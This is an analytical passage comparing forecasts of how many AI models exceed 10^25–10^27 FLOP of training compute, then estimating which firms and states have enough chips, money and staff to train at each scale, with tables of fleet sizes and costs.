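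number of new models between a and b = ln(b/a) / s

For models near the frontier, a is M/10 and b is M, so the number is ln(10)/s. With s = 0.158, the median share in the forecast, this comes to 2.303/0.158 = 14.6 models a year, which matches the published 14 to 16. The formula doesn't contain M, so the frontier count stays the same however large the runs become. The top tenfold range gets ten times as much compute as the one below it, but each model in it also uses ten times as much, so both contain the same number of models.

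The number of new models above a fixed threshold T each year is ln(M/T)/s. This number rises with M because T stays fixed while the largest run grows, so the range between them covers more and more orders of magnitude. If M grows 4.1-fold a year, each year brings about 9 more new models than the year before (ln(4.1)/0.158). Because the yearly number rises steadily, the running total grows roughly with the square of the time since the largest run passed the threshold, so when that time doubles, the total is about four times as large.

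The table compares the formula with the simulation year by year. The total starts at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. The 2027 figures also account for the fall in the training share from 40% to 30%. The "simulation" columns show the differences between successive published medians.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^25, formula | New above 10^25, simulation | New above 10^26, formula | New above 10^26, simulation |
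|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| 2027 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 34 |

The formula gives totals of 164 models above 10^25 FLOP and 82 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, including the 23 that the simulation has above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The published medians are 165 and 81.

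The frontier count therefore holds steady largely because Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of all training compute has no trend. If that share grew, fewer models would be near the frontier. The actual count varied in the past. The database has 7 new models near the frontier in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

The level of the frontier count depends on the same share. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, they drew the share evenly from between 5% and 50%, with a median of 27.5%. The formula then gives about 8 models near the frontier, and their simulation gave 9 for 2021, 2022 and 2023. For the forecast, they switched to a distribution that favours smaller shares because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. That change accounts for most of the rise from 9 models to about 15. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral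 as examples of newcomers, of which only xAI was still near the frontier by mid-2025.

Other assumptions matter more for the fixed counts. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with several of them changed, and got these medians for the end of 2028:

| Assumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 81 |
| Largest run's share drawn evenly from 5–50% | 137 | 68 |
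| Historical growth rate given 10% of the weight | 150 | 64 |
| Historical growth rate given 50% of the weight | 195 | 101 |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 105 |
| Much more of the training compute goes to smaller models | 359 | 113 |

The last row is a rough correction for a gap in the data. The database includes only notable models (those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important). Most models near the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones do not. By 2028, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest run, so the database could omit many such models. Kumar and Manning therefore consider their medians closer to a lower bound.

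They also report a test with a milder shift towards smaller models, but its results, including every interval, are identical to those of the test with 70–90% of compute in training. One set was probably copied by mistake. The error is more likely in the results for the milder shift, which show 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with 23 in the main forecast and 19 with the stronger shift.

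### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI builds its forecast from six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest run: the cost of the hardware, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. The other three are the total number of notable models released each year, the number near the frontier, and the historical distribution of model sizes. The method adjusts that distribution so that the chosen number of models is near the frontier, then draws the year's models from it.

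Hardware spending, the total number of models and the number near the frontier vary between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

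In the median scenario, past trends continue and the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction but then stop increasing their spending, and only one or two developers maintain even that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers have the money for large runs.

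Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all this training. Its first projection required too much, so Epoch AI lowered the assumed hardware spending for 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Even then, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts, while Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have on the order of 100 gigawatts by 2030. It called the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely.

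Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, mainly because it uses a longer history. In the median year since 2010, only three models were near the largest run. Its conservative scenario keeps that number. Its median scenario extends the historical growth of 11% a year, which reaches 11 models in 2030 and implies 6 or 7 in 2025. Kumar and Manning's data start in 2017, and the number was between 7 and 19 in 2020–2023, the years they used for testing. Their median for 2025 is 14.

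Different definitions may add to the difference, since Epoch AI describes merging models built on the same training run and Kumar and Manning do not.

The two methods give closer results for 2030. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all models together use about five times the training compute of the largest run. The largest run's share is therefore about 0.2, and the formula gives 11.5 models near the frontier, close to Epoch AI's 11. Kumar and Manning's median share is 0.158, so their total is about 6.3 times the largest run, which allows a few more models near the frontier.

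Epoch AI forecasts fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, but more above 10^26 FLOP, with about 80 at the start of 2028 compared with their 47. In Epoch AI's forecast, the largest runs grow faster and a greater proportion of models are well below the frontier. Only 11 of the 162 models released in 2030 are close in size to the largest run, but by then 10^26 FLOP is about average for a notable model. The number of models near the frontier strongly affects the forecast in the first few years but hardly affects it by 2030, when the total number of models and the spread of their sizes matter much more.

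### How the methods did on past data

Epoch AI tested its method by withholding recent data. Using data up to 2022, it forecast the number of new models in 2024 above each of the four highest thresholds, and was off by 5 models on average. Using data up to 2019, before GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. These tests extended the trend in training compute directly, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the spending and hardware forecasts. An average error of 5 is also large for the early years at 10^26 FLOP, where the forecast is about 10 models in total.

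Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020–2023, and the true counts were always within the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it looks because they had used data from the same years to choose the inputs, and the intervals were wide. For example, the interval for new models near the frontier in 2023 was 5 to 35, and the true number was 11. They also compared the forecast with 2024, a year they had not used for fitting. It gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's list then had 24. However, they had already set the size of the largest run in 2024 to match GPT-4o.

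### What has happened since

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP was accurate at first. The midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch AI's list had 33 in mid-2025. If a second-hand report that the number had more than doubled by May 2026 is right, the total was then slightly above their median forecast.

Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning or Epoch AI forecast. For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning's median was 7 and Epoch AI's was 10. Only three models released by then have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is doubtful. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning forecast 24, with a 90% interval starting at 12, and Epoch AI forecast about 30, or about 10 in its conservative scenario. The known total is four if we add GPT-6 Astra, based on the New York Times figure.

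Six models from 2025 are estimated to have used at least one-tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. That count is in line with Epoch AI's median path and just below Kumar and Manning's interval of 7 to 25.

The gap at 10^26 could mean that developers have trained fewer large models than expected, or that they have trained some without disclosing the compute. There is evidence for both explanations.

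Slow growth in the largest run does not explain the gap. With the actual records of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 10^27 in 2026, and the same share of 0.158, the formula gives:

ln(5)/0.158 + ln(10)/0.158 ≈ 10 + 15 = 25 models above 10^26

This is almost the same as Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24. The largest run was bigger than their assumptions implied in 2025 and smaller in 2026, and these differences roughly cancel out. The missing models should have been between 10^26 FLOP and the record.

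Total compute may have grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth also includes a rising share of chips in use for AI. But if training compute had grown only 2.5-fold a year in 2025 and 2026, the formula would give 16 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, which would explain less than half of the gap.

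Another possible reason is how companies divide their compute between final training runs and other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research and development spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

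OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute, compared with the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry. Their share of operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

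A low share does not by itself make the forecast too high, because the projection in effect starts from the training compute of models released in 2023. An error in the share makes little difference if it is the same every year, but a fall in the share since 2023 would lower the count. OpenAI spent a smaller part of its compute on research and development in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests such a fall, but there are no comparable figures for final training runs over the whole period.

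The best evidence that developers really have trained fewer large models comes from Anthropic, which disclosed that most of its 2026 releases were below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic could afford larger runs. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that compute cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. At the rental prices used to estimate Grok 4's cost, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so half of that $8.9 billion would have paid for more than 40 such runs.

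OpenAI had made a similar choice a year earlier. Until GPT-5, each main GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, but OpenAI used less pretraining compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had warned that its forecast assumed compute would be used in a familiar way, and that the effect of models doing more computation while answering was an open question.

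Missing disclosure is also part of the explanation, because a model without a compute estimate cannot enter the count above 10^26, however large it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs for the parameter-based formula. Companies keep their compute totals secret mainly for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that publishing even the company's rough statement put it at a competitive disadvantage.

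The formula gives a rough estimate of how many models are missing from the known count. Using the actual records for 2025 and 2026, and assuming the largest run takes 50% of each year's training compute, the highest share Kumar and Manning allow, it gives about 8 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. It gives only the four known models if that share is about 98%. The highest share in the historical data is 78%, in 2018, which Kumar and Manning treat as an outlier. So there are probably several undisclosed models above 10^26 FLOP, most likely recent Google models and Anthropic's largest. A true total of around 8 to 16 would fit the evidence, well below both forecasts. The total could be lower if many developers, like Anthropic, now do most of their training just below 10^26 FLOP, because the formula assumes that the spread of training compute across models hasn't changed.

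### From models to organizations

Neither forecast covers how many organizations will train these models. Epoch AI named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work, because it would help show how competitive AI development will become. There will certainly be fewer developers than models, and the difference has been growing.

In 2024, Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gained 17 models and eight new developers. In the first half of 2025, it gained 12 models but only one new developer. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had developed 19 of the 33 models on the list.

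A developer that has the hardware for one large run can soon do many more at the same scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, each of which would count towards the total above 10^25 FLOP. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027. One company could then train as many models in a month as Kumar and Manning expect the whole world to have released by the end of 2028. No company would want to release that many, but the number of models above 10^25 FLOP could keep rising without new developers.

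The forecasts therefore imply only a wide range for the number of developers. If the average stayed at 2.75 models per developer, as in mid-2025, 165 models would mean about 60 developers by the end of 2028. If only one new developer appeared for every dozen new models, as in the first half of 2025, there would be about 23. The lower estimate uses only six months of data, and cheaper computing should make it easier for others to reach the threshold. New developers are also more likely to be missing from the data. Of at least 324 models that Epoch AI thought were above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, only 156 met its criteria for notable models. As 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the frontier, a small company's first model at that scale could also go uncounted.

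The six near-frontier models from 2025 came from four developers, with two each from xAI and Anthropic. At the same ratio, Kumar and Manning's 15 models a year would mean about ten developers, and Epoch AI's 6 or 7 would mean four or five. The largest run's share of all training compute also limits how many developers can match it. As Kumar and Manning point out, at most two developers can train at that scale if the run takes 50% of the total. If it takes 5%, at most twenty can. At their median of about 16%, the limit is six. The actual number would be lower, because a year's training compute also has to cover all the smaller models.

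## How many firms have enough chips for each scale of run

Counting the firms that could train at a given scale, rather than those known to have done so, requires working out how many chips a run of that scale needs and then which firms have that many.

### From chips to FLOP

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so at 40% utilization one chip performs:

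9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and each further factor of ten in compute needs ten times as many. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization, 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
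| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 30% utilization | 3,900 | 39,000 | 390,000 |
| 50% utilization | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 30 days | 9,800 | 98,000 | 980,000 |
| 180 days | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |

Together these assumptions have a larger effect, and can change the number of chips needed by a factor of 20. A developer needs about 6,500 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP if it trains in 8-bit arithmetic for 180 days at 50% utilization, but 130,000 if it trains in 16-bit for 30 days at 30%. A firm short of chips can train for longer, though its competitors will be releasing better models in the meantime.

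Reinforcement learning needs more chips than pretraining for the same number of operations, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning (1–10% in their appendix). If half of a 10^26-operation run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest pretraining at 40%, the run would need about 73,000 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000.

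### The five largest fleets

Developers use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak 8-bit speed of each kind of chip by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips of that kind. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has since bought. The last column gives the share of each fleet that a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy under the standard assumptions.

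| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 18% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 25% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 29% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 48% |

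All five had enough chips to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, even if each fleet was at the low end of its interval. Each had at least 18 times as many chips as a 10^26 FLOP run needs. The ranking is less certain because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the steps for converting that capacity into a number of chips.

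Epoch AI first adjusts the power figure to allow for rounding and for a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overhead as well as computing equipment. It also assumes that OpenAI's figure is more likely to be slightly too low than too high. The median after these adjustments is 1.95 GW.

Epoch AI then works out which chips were using that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold about three months earlier.

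Finally, it divides the power by the amount each chip needs. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100-equivalents with only H100s and 2.4 million with only GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million reflects a mixture of chips.

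As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

Epoch AI had less to go on for the other developers:

- For Anthropic, it relied on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put its rival's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. One campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total above a million is plausible.
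- Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were running. It estimates that DeepMind had 46% of these, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.
- Meta owned about 2.3 million, but used roughly half of those in operation to choose which posts and advertisements people see.
- SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two well-documented sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Even so, the documentation puts its total at 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in Epoch AI's announcement.

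Epoch AI has no comparable estimates for the end of 2026, but the fleets have grown a lot. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. With newer chips, that suggests computing capacity will grow about fourfold, which would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million in mid-2026, and its own AI lab could use about 1.1 million of them.

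### What is left for one training run

A developer can't use all its chips for one training run. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and the pressure to serve more is increasing. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Most of the remaining compute goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for between 9.6% (OpenAI) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of research and development compute spending. They were a minority of spending even at MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent only $141 million and $216 million on such compute in a year. MiniMax's share is the least certain because its video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the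 Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, similar to Z.ai's.

These shares give a rough idea of how much final training each of the five large fleets could support. Suppose each developer spends half of its compute on research and development, as OpenAI did, and between 9.6% and 22.6% of that half on final runs. Its December 2025 fleet would then provide the following amounts over a full year, at 40% utilization:

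| Developer | Compute for all final runs in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0–2.5 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.9–2.2 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 0.7–1.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.6–1.4 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.4–0.9 × 10^27 |

At the low end of the estimates, only OpenAI could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, and it would have almost no compute left for other models that year. At the high end, four of the five firms could complete one. All five could train at least three models with 10^26 FLOP each. These estimates fit the reported size of GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP, which OpenAI could have trained even without the chips it added in 2026.

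Developers don't have to keep to these shares. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, more than the low estimate for SpaceXAI's entire year, so xAI probably put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI did. A company that wanted to set a record could postpone experiments or limit its users. The five developers with enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run are therefore an upper limit for this group, and the one to four that could do it without changing how they divide their compute are a better guide to what they would choose.

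For a conventional training run, the chips also need to be close together or have very fast connections. This was less of an obstacle at the largest sites by late 2025. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest at the time, could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. That is about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take around two months. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice this capacity by the end of 2026.

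Other fleets were more scattered. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's chips were split almost equally between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either site alone would have needed about 105 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. Companies also don't always use all of a large site to train one model. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000.

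Another problem with estimates based on chip sales is that some of the chips are not yet running. Installation takes weeks or months, and overheating racks delayed many GB200s in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of that year, but that only 12–16 million were in operation.

### Renting and owning

The list of firms that own AI chips differs from the list of firms that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A count of owners would include Oracle, which mainly rents its chips to others, but leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned almost none despite being two of the three developers with the most compute.

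Anthropic relies heavily on renting. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Renting can also move a firm up the ranking quickly. xAI had been the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it also arranged to rent 110,000 from SpaceX starting in October 2026. That deal would leave SpaceXAI with about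 0.8 million H100-equivalents for its own use unless SpaceX added more.

A tenant can lose its chips just as quickly. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), lists the price of the May agreements as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, which is shorter than a 100-day training run.

Anthropic's other main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend less on these competitors, it is now arranging for partners to build and run data centres, which it will rent for $125.2 billion over five years.

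Governments can also restrict renting. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a US effort to limit Chinese developers' access to chips. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 is part of that effort, which according to Parekh extends to Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres outside China.

### Money, staff, data and networking

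At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, one of 10^26 about $140 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. The estimate for Grok 4 implies only $100 million for 10^26 because it is based on higher utilization. Many companies could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The research leading up to a final training run costs much more than the run itself. If final runs account for 9.6–22.6% of research compute spending, a company that trains one model a year at 10^26 FLOP needs a research compute budget of $0.6–1.5 billion. MiniMax's entire budget of $141 million would have paid for one such run, with nothing left for experiments.

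Firms behind the leaders may need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that already work. Denain and Wu found weak evidence of this pattern. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Allen pointed out in *Written Testimony* to a US House committee that the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million for a DeepSeek model covered only the final pretraining run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

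Staff also matter, though they are harder to count than chips. Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of chips and money, yet Epoch AI considers their work on large models less mature than Google's or Meta's. Meta never released its Behemoth model. In 2025 it spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it offered researchers very high pay.

The need for data grows more slowly than the need for chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B's did. If the developer scaled parameters and data equally, each would grow about fivefold, to roughly 2 trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens. Part of that text would probably have to be synthetic or repeated. Developers can also use more of the compute for reinforcement learning, which needs automatically scored tasks rather than more text.

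Slow connections between chips reduce utilization. The H800, which Nvidia made for China under US export rules, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume only 15–35% utilization for pretraining on it. At 25%, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 47,000 chips rather than 29,000, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ considerably in what they can train.

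### Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese firms and newer laboratories

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by the five largest owners' combined share and the estimates for Google and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon each had more than a million. Either could train a model with 10^26 FLOP using less than 3% of its chips. A run of 10^27 would be a harder choice because it could take chips from paying customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave also have many chips, but counting them alongside the developers that rent from them would count the same chips twice.

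Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI does not break this total down by company. A company with a tenth of it would need 29% of its chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so only a handful of companies could do one comfortably. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than a quarter of all the chips that Chinese companies own.

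The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and both could be substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That could mean 0.7 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip and whether the figure includes cooling. Epoch AI had thought it unlikely that smuggling amounted to millions of chips. If the higher figures are right and a few firms have most of the smuggled chips, one of them might be able to reach 10^27 FLOP.

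Money is also tighter in China. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups have much less to spend.

Several newer labs have famous founders and billions of dollars but have disclosed little about their chips. The forecasting service FutureSearch has tried to estimate their capacity in gigawatts. With Nvidia's GB300 chips, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 36 megawatts, including cooling, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 360 megawatts.

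- Reflection AI has the best-documented fleet. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s, and FutureSearch puts its total capacity at 80–120 megawatts. That is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP with 30–45% of its chips.
- Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025 and uses Google's cloud. It could afford a 10^26 run several times over, but hasn't disclosed how many chips it has.
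- Thinking Machines Lab agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt. FutureSearch expects about 0.7 GW by the end of 2028 and considers finance the main obstacle.
- Discovery Loop, which the former Google researcher Jeff Dean and three colleagues launched in August 2026, gets its compute from Google. Neither company has published an amount.
- Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, the company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have published no figures either. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable is 0.11 GW by the end of 2028.

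The table gives rough ranges for late 2026, based on the chip estimates and what is known about each group's money and experience. The lower bounds are more certain than the upper bounds, especially at 10^25 FLOP.

| Group | Could train at 10^25 FLOP | Could train at 10^26 FLOP | Could train at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 3–5 |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 2 | 2 | 0–2 |
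| Chinese companies | 6–15 | 2–6 | 0–1 |
| Newer laboratories | 3–6 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Others, such as NVIDIA, Mistral and Aramco | 3–12 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Total | 19–40 | 10–18 | 3–8 |

At 10^27 FLOP, the low figure for the five leading developers applies if Meta and SpaceXAI keep most of their chips for other work. At 10^26 FLOP, the main uncertainty is how Chinese companies have divided their chips. Even the low total of ten firms is more than three times the number with a model estimated or reported to be above 10^26 FLOP. Some of the others may have trained such a model without disclosing it. For the rest, the research needed to make a run of that size worthwhile is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the final run.

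## How many states could train at each scale

AI companies often train on chips in other countries, so the number of states able to train at a given scale depends on how training runs are assigned to states. One count includes the countries where a company has already trained at that scale. Another includes the countries with enough AI chips on their territory, whoever owns them. A third includes the governments that own enough chips themselves.

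Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a data centre in Abu Dhabi for which the three counts differ. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, probably owns the chips, and OpenAI is the user. If OpenAI trained a model there, the run would count for the United States by company and for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) by territory. It would count for no government unless G42 is treated as part of the Emirati state.

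Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish a company's home country from the country where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, while four activities take place on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

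The table gives rough counts for December 2026. If the reported size of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is right, the 10^26 column also gives the number of states near the frontier.

| What counts as being able to train | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company based there is known to have done it | 4 or more | 1 or more | 0 |
| Enough chips are installed on its territory | 30 or more | 10–30 | 2–6 |
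| Its government owns enough chips | Several | 1–2 | 0 |

### Countries whose companies have done it

In mid-2025, developers in four countries had models above 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 26 came from American developers, four from Chinese ones, two from Mistral in France and one from Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's inclusion is the least certain because it depends on a single model, with a low-precision compute estimate only 10% above the threshold.

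Only the United States had a developer above 10^26 FLOP or near the frontier, though China would also have had one near the frontier if the estimate for Zhipu's largest model was too low.

Since then, the two largest known runs, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, have also been American. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, last updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Chinese developers may well have passed 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it. Developers in other countries may have joined the four at 10^25 FLOP, but there is too little public information for 2026 to say which.

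The count also depends on how models are assigned to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model by its authors' institutions, so one model can count for several countries. Poleg divides such a model's compute equally among them. The choice of method matters most for the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind is based in London. A count by institution could include the UK because of Gemini, while a count by parent company would assign Gemini only to the United States.

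### Countries with enough chips on their territory

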